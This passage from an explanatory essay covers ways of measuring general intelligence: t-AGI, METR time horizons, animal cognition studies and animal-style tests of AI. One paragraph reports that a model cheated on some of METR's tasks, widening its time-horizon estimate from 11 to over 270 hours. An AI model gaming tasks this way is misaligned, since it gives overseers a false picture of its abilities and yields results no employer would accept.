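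Ngo stops at a year because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. He expected time to be a good measure of progress because staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people, and because training a model on long tasks takes more computation and calendar time. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, almost one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

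The definition still uses the word "most" twice, so a system that beats 51% of experts on 51% of one-hour tasks would be a one-hour AGI, even though it could be unable to do almost half of an expert's short tasks. Unlike the percentile levels, t also specifies the length of the work. A Competent system on those levels might match the median lawyer on every question that takes ten minutes and be useless for a case that takes a year.

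Ngo also extends the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working for a year. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

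They restrict those experts to the technology of 2010. Better tools and education keep making people more capable, so a human standard rises over time unless it is tied to a date. Without a date, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. Nobody will ever run this comparison as an experiment. The nearest substitute is to look at what a research field achieved between 2010 and 2020, but a model trained on that decade's papers already has the answers in its training data.

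### METR's time horizon

METR, the testing organisation whose definition of AGI appeared earlier, puts a related idea into practice with a measure called the time horizon. Its staff collect tasks with a clear standard of success and have skilled people do them, recording how long the successful attempts take. Where they have no such record, they estimate the time. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

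P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It refers to the person's working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, because t/h is then a quarter and 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. If k is 0.5, success falls off more gradually and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

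| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
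| GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The steps in the table are therefore approximate, but the correction is small compared with the growth. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019.

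A forecast depends heavily on which doubling rate continues. Going from 12-hour tasks in February 2026 to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 3.8 doublings. Models would reach that length in early 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in early 2028 if each takes 196 days.

### How a time horizon differs from t-AGI

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon does not make it a 12-hour AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, including machine learning and computer security, whereas t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks. Todd says that models at about the same time could do programming tasks of several hours but still often failed at simple web navigation, which takes people a few minutes. Their time horizon for web navigation would presumably have been much shorter than for programming.

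Ngo and METR also use human performance differently. Ngo gives experts a fixed time and requires the machine to do better than most of them. METR requires a model only to meet the task's standard, and uses the time people take to measure the task's length. If an expert needs two hours to write a program that passes its tests, a model whose program also passes has succeeded by METR's measure, even if most experts would have written a cleaner one in the same two hours. Only Ngo's comparison makes sense for work with no clear point of success, such as an essay or a business plan, and someone would have to judge the results.

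Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Copying a long register by hand might take a clerk a week, but a computer can do it in a second. METR's curve fits only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The measured times also depend on the tools people use. If programmers with AI assistants now do an eight-hour task in two hours, a tester who timed them again would find that the model's horizon had shrunk, even though the model was the same. Other researchers have built scales of difficulty that do not use human time.

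### Reliability and very long tasks

The 50% mark suits researchers because the curve is easiest to estimate there, but a model at that mark fails half the time. If a project has five steps and each must succeed, a model with a 50% chance at every step completes the project 3% of the time, and one with an 80% chance completes it 33% of the time.

Horizons are far shorter at 80% than at 50%. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. So which of two models ranks higher can depend on the success rate a buyer needs. Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon shows how long a task can be if the model must almost never fail. With the four-hour horizon and k = 1 from the earlier example, the model would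 be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes.

METR has few tasks at the long end of the scale. Of the 228 in its January 2026 set, 31 take a person eight hours or more. Even if each of those 31 counted as an independent trial, a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68% on them. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people have to spend days or weeks doing each one to time it.

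Time-horizon estimates have become fragile. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the attempts in which the model cheated are scored. The highest figure is almost 25 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Counting those attempts as failures is reasonable if the horizon should measure honest work, though the model might have been able to do the tasks properly. If they count as successes, the model gets credit for results that no employer would accept. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

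## How cognition is compared across animal species

Percentiles and time horizons both depend on people who can do the tasks. Comparative psychologists study how mental abilities differ between species, without human performance as a reference. Animals can't read instructions or explain their answers, so researchers infer their abilities from their behaviour. Some researchers give several species the same tasks, while others count reports of what animals do in the wild.

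### A general factor within a species and across species

The g factor describes differences between people, and researchers have looked for two similar factors in animals. The first is a general factor within a species, also written g, meaning that a mouse that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Researchers look for it by giving a broad battery of tests to many individuals of one species. The second is a general factor across species, in which species that score well on one measure tend to score well on others. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) uses a capital G for this second factor. Finding G requires scores for many species on every measure, so testing more individuals of one species does not help.

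Either factor can exist without the other. Suppose three monkeys of species A score 1, 2 and 3 on a memory test and 3, 2 and 1 on a tool test. Three monkeys of species B each score 4 points higher than their counterparts in A on both tests, and three of species C each score 8 points higher. In each species, the monkey with the best memory is the worst with tools, so the correlation between the tests is −1 and there is no g. But the species averages are 2, 6 and 10 on both tests, a correlation of +1. A researcher who pooled all nine monkeys would get a correlation of 0.88 and might mistake it for g. Pooling language models from several years causes the same problem.

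Neither factor measures how general any one animal is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g is a feature of a population.

### Apes and children on the same tasks

The best-known direct comparison is by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and none of the participants had seen the tests before. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

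The study compared two explanations of human intelligence. The first is that people have more general intelligence than apes, so they should be ahead by a similar amount on everything. The second, which Herrmann and colleagues favour, is that people have special skills for learning from one another, and most other human abilities grow out of those. Finding an age at which children match apes at dealing with objects but are already far ahead at dealing with other individuals would count against the first explanation. Comparing apes with adults could not settle the question, because adults have had years of language and schooling.

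Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after someone moves it, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach food. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
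| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The totals fit the second explanation closely, but two of the tasks have a large effect on them. Each total is the average of three scales, and each scale is the average of its tasks. The stick task counts for a quarter of the causality scale, although each participant had only one try. The success rate was 74% for chimpanzees and 23% for children. Without that task, the children would lead on the physical total by 73% to 67%. The social learning scale consists of a single task with three trials. Without that scale, the children's lead on the social total would shrink from 38 points to 20.

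Leads of 20 points and six points are still uneven, so the result holds, though the contrast is weaker than the totals suggest. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on the causality tasks that did not involve handling a tool. They suggest that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

They also acknowledge that people designed and gave the tests, but reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. However, they chose social tasks that matter for taking part in human culture, and note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on such tasks but worse on physical ones. People have bred dogs to live with humans, so these social scores may partly measure how well a species is attuned to people.

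### Self-control in 36 species

A larger study by Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) used only two tasks but tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches someone move it to another, and fails if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the side.

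MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain volume best predicted how well a species did in tests of self-control, while social group size predicted little. They concluded that self-control had evolved along with brain size and a varied diet.

*The comparative science of "self-control"* disputes that conclusion. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, but the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back an unhelpful movement. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* calls this simpler skill motor self-regulation and questions whether the task measures even that. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward. A parrot might do poorly at the cylinder because it cannot stop itself from reaching, or because it has no experience of food behind something transparent.

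The link between performance and brain size also depends on which animals are tested. MacLean and colleagues had tested few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do about as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reports that brain size was related to performance among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals.

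The reanalysis also claims that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task, where an animal choosing at random among three cups would be right a third of the time. The evidence for monkeys and apes is strong because it comes from 14 species. The evidence that other animals lack the skill is much weaker, because the comparison included six species of prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives), three of birds and only one of rodents. One species cannot show how rodents vary, and three bird species would reveal only a very large and consistent effect.

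### Counting reports from the wild

Laboratory tests are hard to give to dozens of species, and a test that suits one may be unfair to another. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used published observations instead. They searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years for four kinds of behaviour: solving a problem in a new way, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food such as nuts from their shells. They took records of a fifth, deceiving other animals, from an existing collection. Their data covered 62 primate species.

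A raw count of reports would mostly reflect which species people have studied most. Reader and colleagues therefore used the number of articles on each species to estimate how many reports to expect, and scored the species by how far its actual count was above or below that estimate. They also left out most cases that fit two categories, such as an inventive use of a tool, because counting one event in both would create a correlation between them.

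One component accounted for 65% of the variation between species in the five measures. By the formula used earlier for language models, this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.56 between each pair of measures. The 65% figure is slightly above the 40–60% that is usual for tests given to people. All five measures were strongly related to the component, from deception (0.74) to tool use (0.88).

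Next, they added diet variety, the share of fruit in the diet and social group size for the 44 species with full data. The five original measures again grouped together in the first component, and the three new ones mostly formed a second. This makes it unlikely that the first component only reflects a varied diet or a busy social life. Species that scored higher on the first component also tended to have larger brain volumes and to learn better in captivity. The captive tests are useful support because they do not depend on what field researchers chose to record.

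Correcting for the number of articles cannot remove every bias in reporting. If people who study chimpanzees look for tool use and people who study lemurs look at mating, an equal number of articles on each will still contain more reports of tool use in chimpanzees. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes, among other checks, to see whether a few famous species explained the result. Their result is good evidence for G among primates, at least in the abilities that observers notice and record. It does not show whether individuals within a species that do well at one task also do well at others.

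### How strong the evidence for general intelligence is

The evidence for g comes from many small studies that disagree. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of g in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds, with one factor typically accounting for about 40% of the variation. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues looked for g in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009). Reader and colleagues report that individual tamarins' results were correlated across 11 tasks. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) extends the evidence to pigeons.

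Other studies have reported negative results. *A Modular Mind?* reports that one factor could not account for the differences Herrmann and colleagues found among individual chimpanzees on 15 tasks. It also reports that long-tailed macaques differed from olive baboons in particular abilities rather than in general. A 2021 paper by Aellen and colleagues is titled *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*.

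An earlier review, *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2020), found that results from animal test batteries were inconsistent, with some similarities to the human pattern.

Many of the studies are too small to settle the matter. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that other researchers typically tested fewer than 20 animals. In three of the studies it discusses, 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. With so few animals, principal component analysis can produce a factor largely from chance correlations. If six tests are completely unrelated, each should account for a sixth of the variation, or 17%, but in a sample of 20 animals the first component typically accounts for roughly 30%. A result of 40% is therefore less impressive than it seems when compared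 with 17%.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, a meta-analysis and reanalysis of existing data, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that the usual method of reducing many measures to one or two components can mislead if done incorrectly. They recommend mixed models, which keep each ability separate and estimate how the abilities vary together. When they applied these models to data on related animals, they found genetic links between abilities that the usual method would have hidden.

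Noisy tests weaken correlations, so a weak correlation between two tests does not prove that the abilities behind them are unrelated. Suppose pheasants' results on two sittings of the same test correlate at 0.4, and a second test is equally unreliable. If the abilities behind the two tests correlate at 0.5, the results will correlate at only about 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). The pheasant study found mostly weak correlations even between quite similar colour-learning tasks, so this kind of noise is a real possibility. Longer tests and more animals would help to distinguish noise from unrelated abilities.

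Even a statistically robust general factor (g) might not reflect intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but calls it a statistical construct until further evidence supports a stronger interpretation. A dog that likes exploring new things might do better on every test because it engages more with the equipment, or because it has learned more from years of exploring. A healthy dog might also do better than a sick one on every test.

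*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) treats this question most fully. It defines general intelligence as the ability to reason and adapt behaviour flexibly, rather than as a high score on a factor. The alternative is a mind made of specialised parts, each of which evolved to solve one recurring problem. Birds that store food, for example, can have an excellent memory for places without being better at anything else. Specialised behaviour can look clever until something disturbs it. A digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva and prey has to restart the whole sequence.

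An animal can learn a skill slowly and then perform it automatically, so speed and ease do not reliably show whether a skill comes from a specialised part of the mind or from general ability. Burkart and colleagues recommend looking for variation in skills. If genetically similar groups have different skills, the animals probably learned them. For example, chimpanzees in some communities see a stick as a possible tool, while those in others do not.

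Burkart and colleagues conclude that the studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still need to show that the factor is general intelligence, particularly in primates. Work on rodents has come closest to meeting their criteria, while such work on primates and birds has hardly begun. There is good evidence that primate species differ on a broad common factor, moderate evidence that test results correlate within a few species such as mice, and still only weak evidence that either pattern reflects an ability to reason across many kinds of problem.

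### The objection to a ladder of species

The oldest way to compare animals is to rank them on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then reptiles, birds, rats, cats and monkeys, and people at the top. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this practice in a 1969 paper subtitled "Why there is no theory in comparative psychology". Evolution produced a branching tree, and living species are the ends of its branches, so no living fish is an ancestor of any living rat, and no rat is an ancestor of any monkey. Even if test scores rise steadily from goldfish to pigeon to rat to monkey, they therefore do not show the stages through which intelligence evolved.

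Biologists can avoid this mistake by placing scores on the evolutionary tree. Reader and colleagues did this and found that high general scores had evolved at least four times independently, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Capuchins are New World monkeys, which split from the other three groups' lineage long before great apes existed, so their high scores cannot be a step on the way to apes. The average scores do not form a clear ladder either. Apes averaged 1.55, well above the rest, but the differences among Old World monkeys (−0.02), New World monkeys (−0.26) and prosimians (−0.48) were not statistically significant. Ravens fit a ladder even less well, since *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they match great apes in both areas on a test battery like Herrmann's.

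Hodos and Campbell's argument does not rule out ranking living animals by what they can do. A zoologist can rank a cheetah, a horse and an ostrich by speed without claiming that any of them descended from another. Ranking animals by intelligence is harder because someone has to choose the tasks. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a review of 40 years of research which argues that psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people. A test battery that required finding thousands of seeds months after burying them might rank some birds above most people. That would not make the result on Herrmann's tasks wrong, but both results would measure performance on the chosen tasks rather than intelligence as such.

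### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail went further and proposed that all vertebrates apart from humans are equally intelligent. He meant this as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence ruled it out. When one species does worse than another on a test, the cause might be its eyesight, its ability to handle the equipment, or how much it wants the reward. A goldfish can go for days without food, so a pellet may matter less to it than to a hungry rat. As *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) explains, he also doubted that intelligent behaviour in animals needed anything more than associative learning, in which an animal links events, such as a sound and food.

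His first point is a sound rule for interpreting failures, and it applies to most of the studies above. As a claim about animals, though, it is hard to test, because a defender can always suggest another difference in eyesight or appetite that nobody has ruled out. Failing to disprove equality is also not evidence for it. If 10 rats and 10 fish get similar results on a noisy test, the test may have missed a difference.

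Researchers can at least test particular suggestions. If they suspect hunger, they can test both species at several levels of hunger. If fish do worse at every level, hunger is not a good explanation. Herrmann and colleagues checked temperament by recording how readily each participant approached new people, objects and rewards. The children were shyer than the apes but did much better on the social tasks, and shyness did not predict social scores in any of the three species, so it cannot explain the children's lead. On the physical tasks, however, bolder apes did better than timid ones, which is the kind of influence that worried Macphail.

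*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* uses research on birds to reply to both of Macphail's doubts. It argues that intelligence does vary between species and that associative learning alone does not guide everything birds do. The second claim is harder to prove, because a long enough history of rewards can explain many performances after the fact. The role of associative learning also affects how to interpret g. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that associative learning matters more to animals' results on test batteries than to people's, and that people more often work out a rule. If so, general factors in mice and humans could be statistically similar but have different causes.

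### Distracted dogs and Clever Hans

A test can wrongly suggest that an animal lacks an ability such as object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In a hard test of object permanence, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the treat there and shows that the container is empty. A child of about two will usually look behind the screen. Dogs often fail, and for years this seemed to show that they could not work out where an unseen object had gone.

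Dogs that fail to find a hidden object after its container is moved may have been distracted by the moving container. Holly Miller and colleagues (2009), in *Object permanence in dogs*, hid a treat in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and then turned the beam. The dogs found the treat after a quarter turn, which moved both containers to new places, but failed after a half turn, which swapped the containers' positions. They also failed if they could not see which way the beam had turned, so they were not relying on smell alone. The dogs could keep track of a hidden object when the set-up did not draw their attention to the wrong place.

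The opposite error is to credit an animal with an ability it does not have. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who, in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A committee looked for fraud and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans was almost always wrong. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the count reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

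False failures and false successes both come from treating a test result as a direct measure of an ability, and researchers can address both by changing one part of the test at a time. If they suspect a false failure, they remove a demand unrelated to the ability, such as having to ignore a moving container. If they suspect a false success, they remove a possible shortcut, such as cues from the questioner's posture.

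Following a person's cues can be an error in one test and the right answer in another. Hans could not add, but he was extremely good at reading people, which is close to what Herrmann's communication scale measures. In that study, the experimenter sat facing each participant, often with a reward hidden between them. This setup is fair when the task is to understand a human signal, but for a task about space, it would be safer if the experimenter did not know where the reward was.

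### Profiles and partial orderings

Averaging each species' physical and social totals in Herrmann's study gives scores of 71% for the children, 52% for the chimpanzees and 46% for the orangutans. These scores depend on giving the two areas equal weight, and they don't show that chimpanzees were three times as successful as children on one task.

A partial ordering is a weaker claim that does not depend on weights. One species ranks above another only if it does better on at least one task and worse on none. Otherwise, the pair is unranked. If only statistically significant differences across the 16 tasks are counted, chimpanzees rank above orangutans because they did better on four tasks and worse on none. The children rank above orangutans for the same reason. But children and chimpanzees are unranked, because the children did better on nine tasks and the chimpanzees on three: following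 a reward as its location changed, adding quantities and using a stick.

Dogs and chimpanzees also cannot be ranked against each other if, as Herrmann and colleagues say, dogs do better on social tasks and worse on physical ones. More varied tasks will leave more pairs unranked, because each new task gives the lower-scoring species another chance to outscore the other. A broad battery therefore produces a profile for each species but ranks only some pairs. Ranking the rest requires deciding which abilities matter more.

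## Animal tests applied to machines

This kind of profile could describe a machine as well as an animal. If intelligence comes in degrees, and animals have some, a machine could have general intelligence long before it matched a person. A definition of AGI could then use rats or crows as its reference group instead of human adults.

### Intelligence in degrees

In *Artificial and Biological Intelligence*, Kak (2006) complains that people treat AI as all-or-none, meaning that a program either solves the set problem or doesn't. He argues that biological intelligence has gradations. All animals are intelligent enough to survive in their own surroundings, but their results on cognitive tasks could still define a scale.

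In one experiment, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein showed pigeons 80 slides of natural scenes, half of which contained trees, and gave them food for pecking a switch when they saw a tree. The birds could tell the two kinds of slide apart before they had seen all 80. They did equally well with pictures of fish, although pigeons have no obvious evolutionary reason to recognise fish.

Another psychologist, Edward Wasserman, tested whether pigeons could merge categories that look nothing alike. The birds first learned to give one response to cars and people, and a different one to chairs and flowers. He then taught them a new response to one category from each pair, such as people and flowers, and tested whether they would extend it to cars and chairs. In a third experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish a display of identical icons from a display of 16 different ones, and were then tested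 with new icons.

| Experiment | Subjects | Trained items | Untrained items | Share of the above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging categories | Pigeons | 87% | 72% | 59% |
| Merging categories | Preschool children | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Same or different | Pigeons | 83% | 71% | 64% |

The last column assumes that guessing scores 50%. On that assumption, pigeons scored 37 points above chance on the trained pictures and 22 points above on the others, so they kept 22/37 of their advantage. The children scored higher on both but kept almost the same share. Yet pigeons did poorly at picking out an A from two Bs, which any child who can see the letters finds easy. A pigeon's grade therefore depends heavily on the task.

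Kak also wrote that no machine could match Herrnstein's pigeons and that none ever would, because machines cannot use inner representations. This claim has not held up well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, note that neural networks now identify objects in pictures with an accuracy that sometimes exceeds people's. But the case for grading intelligence does not depend on Kak's claim about machines.

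### A profile based on learning

In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) propose measuring general intelligence by degree. They define it as the ability to use the same core mental resources on a wide range of tasks, and find it in many animals, including crows that use tools.

One proposal is to group systems by the kinds of learning they can do. A wide range of organisms learn by association. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, can also learn by watching others of their species. A much smaller group, perhaps only humans and birds, can use causal reasoning to work out how to do a task. That last boundary is doubtful, since chimpanzees did as well as children on Herrmann's causality tasks.

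Shevlin and colleagues would also measure three more abstract abilities: transferring information from one task to another, retaining it over time, and correcting errors. These abilities suit machines because they do not require a body. For example, a tester can check whether learning one task helps a text-only program with the next, but not whether the program copies another's movements.

The proposal has no formulas, but simple ones are easy to devise. Suppose a program needs 1,000 attempts to learn a maze from scratch, but only 400 if it has already learned a different maze. Transfer has then reduced the number of attempts by 60%. If its score on the old maze falls from 90% to 45% while it learns the new one, its retention is 50%. If it makes 20 mistakes and corrects five, its error-correction rate is 25%. A profile would report these figures separately, alongside the kinds of learning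 the program can do.

In 2019 Shevlin and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not come close to animals on any of these measures. AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned to anything but Go, and neural networks tended to forget one task while learning another.

That verdict is partly out of date. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's Astra on 12 sets of robot tasks. The researchers did not retrain the model, but let it study demonstrations and write notes and helper programs for itself. This preparation raised its success rate on four humanoid robot tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. Astra also often noticed when an action had failed and tried again. When the researchers allowed it ten times the usual number of steps on a set of robotic arm tasks, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%.

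Error correction has clearly improved, although Astra could not reliably recover from serious mistakes. The evidence on transfer is weaker, because the demonstrations helped less as the test tasks became less similar to them. The experiments did not measure retention between tests, since every test began in a fresh session with the same notes. They also included no animals, so they cannot show whether Astra now outperforms a crow.

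### The Animal-AI Olympics

Shevlin and colleagues also announced a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which programs controlled a simulated animal. The animal is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees the arena from its own position and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Touching a yellow or green ball earns points, and touching a green one also ends the test. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the test in failure. The program loses points as time passes, which creates an incentive to act quickly, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

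The organisers built 300 tests, almost all adapted from research on animals, with three versions of each. Developers received the arena and every type of object in it, but did not see the tests until the competition was over. Hernández-Orallo explains that if researchers know the task beforehand, they can build their own knowledge into the program, so the result partly measures the researchers. In his view, the team behind Deep Blue, rather than the machine, arguably beat Kasparov.

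*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competing programs on 40 of the tests. Most of the programs used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, each earned 49%, placing them at the 22nd percentile of the children. The table gives their percentiles at each level of the test.

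| Level | What it tests | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in an open arena | 97 | 46 |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | Getting around obstacles | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 79 | 75 |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 33 | 48 |
| 6 | Earlier tasks with new colours | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 62 | 74 |
| 8 | Remembering hidden objects | 25 | 0 |
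| 9 | Comparing quantities | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 32 | 21 |

Both programs performed unevenly across the levels. Each beat the median child on three of the ten, though not the same three. Their overall scores were almost identical, but ironbar was much better at remembering hidden objects and Trrrrr at choosing between rewards.

The most revealing result came from Level 6, where the 30 programs as a group did much worse on a simple search for food when the colours changed, while the children coped. This suggests that the programs had learned to rely on features of the arena that were irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the walls.

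The scores are an imperfect comparison between the programs and children. Children had twice as long for each test, to allow for their slower reactions, and could practise on tutorial rounds first. No age group did reliably better than another, which is surprising for a test of mental abilities that develop during childhood. But children who often played video games with a joystick tended to fall into a different cluster of results from those who didn't, so the scores partly measure skill at controlling a game. Clumsy steering may likewise explain some of the programs' deficit, but it cannot easily explain why a change of colour made them do worse.

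### Training on the tests

The organisers published the tests after the competition, so developers can now train on them. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) did so in *The Animal-AI Environment*, which introduced a new version of the arena. They trained two standard learning programs, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, for 25 million steps on one version of each of the 300 tests, then tested them on all three versions of each test.

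| Program | Place it would have taken out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 1st |
| ironbar | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | 27th |
| Random movements | 60th |
| PPO | 61st |

PPO was trained on the tests but still scored lower than a program that moved at random. The method could work, since Trrrrr and ironbar both used customised versions of it, but Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps on a series of tasks its developer designed. A low score can therefore reflect poor training as much as the limits of a type of program, just as an animal's failure can reflect its upbringing.

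### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same 40 tests that the children took. A model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. The software carried out the script and sent back a new picture. Each model attempted every test three times.

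The models passed some of the tests on the first two levels, but only a few on later levels. The children did better at every level, and no model outperformed the ten best programs from the competition. Giving the models an example of a solved test made no clear difference.

These results understate the models' understanding of the arena. A model saw nothing while a script was running, so it could miss a ball beside it if it turned all the way around. The models often lined up almost correctly with a ball, went past it and had to turn back. They could also send only 30 scripts per test, whereas the children could adjust their course continuously. Each level had only four different tests, so a model that could pass half of all such tests would still fail all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

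All three models date from 2024, so their results are not a guide to how 2026 models would perform. *CheeseBench* (2026), a newer set of tests, is based on published rodent experiments. It gives language models the same general instructions for every experiment and no feedback except a numerical reward, so a model has to discover what the task is, as a rat does. The rodent scores used for comparison are approximate because they come from earlier publications rather than from animals tested alongside the models.

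### Arithmetic and the splitting of text

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz want AI researchers to guard against false failures, like those of the distracted dogs, and false successes, like those of Clever Hans.

Arithmetic is an example of a false failure. Language models have often made mistakes with large numbers, but this may be because of how they receive the numbers rather than because they can't add. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common groups of characters, and the model handles each token as a single symbol. "100" may be one token, with nothing in it to mark the separate digits.

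Suppose the software groups digits in threes from the left, and someone asks the model to add 1234567 and 89012. The model receives the first number as 123, 456 and 7, and the second as 890 and 12. The last token of the first number covers only the units, while the last token of the second covers tens and units, so the model can't simply add the tokens in order. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number, and 89 and 012 for the second. The last tokens then cover the same place values, and adding them gives 579, the last three digits of the correct answer, 1323579.

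Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report that models do far better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem. The original failures were therefore poor evidence that the models could not add, though they still gave an accountant good reason not to trust a model's total for a column of pasted figures, which would be in the same awkward format.

Image recognition is their example of the opposite error. A network may name objects as accurately as people do, but fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. This suggests that it relies on textures and other surface patterns. The failure is strong evidence that the network does not see as people do, but weaker evidence that it sees worse than a pigeon. This is because researchers search for alterations that will fool a network and have made no comparable search for pigeons.

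### Objections to the comparison

Many tasks that are impressive in an animal are trivial for software. A database can store the locations of thousands of buried seeds, but nobody would call it intelligent for that. How hard a task is depends largely on what information the tester gives the program. Choosing the larger of two groups of balls is easy for a program that receives a list of their positions, but none of the 30 programs in the competition averaged a pass on that level, where they had to work from pictures. A tester can therefore remove many of the trivial cases by giving the machine roughly the information an animal would get.

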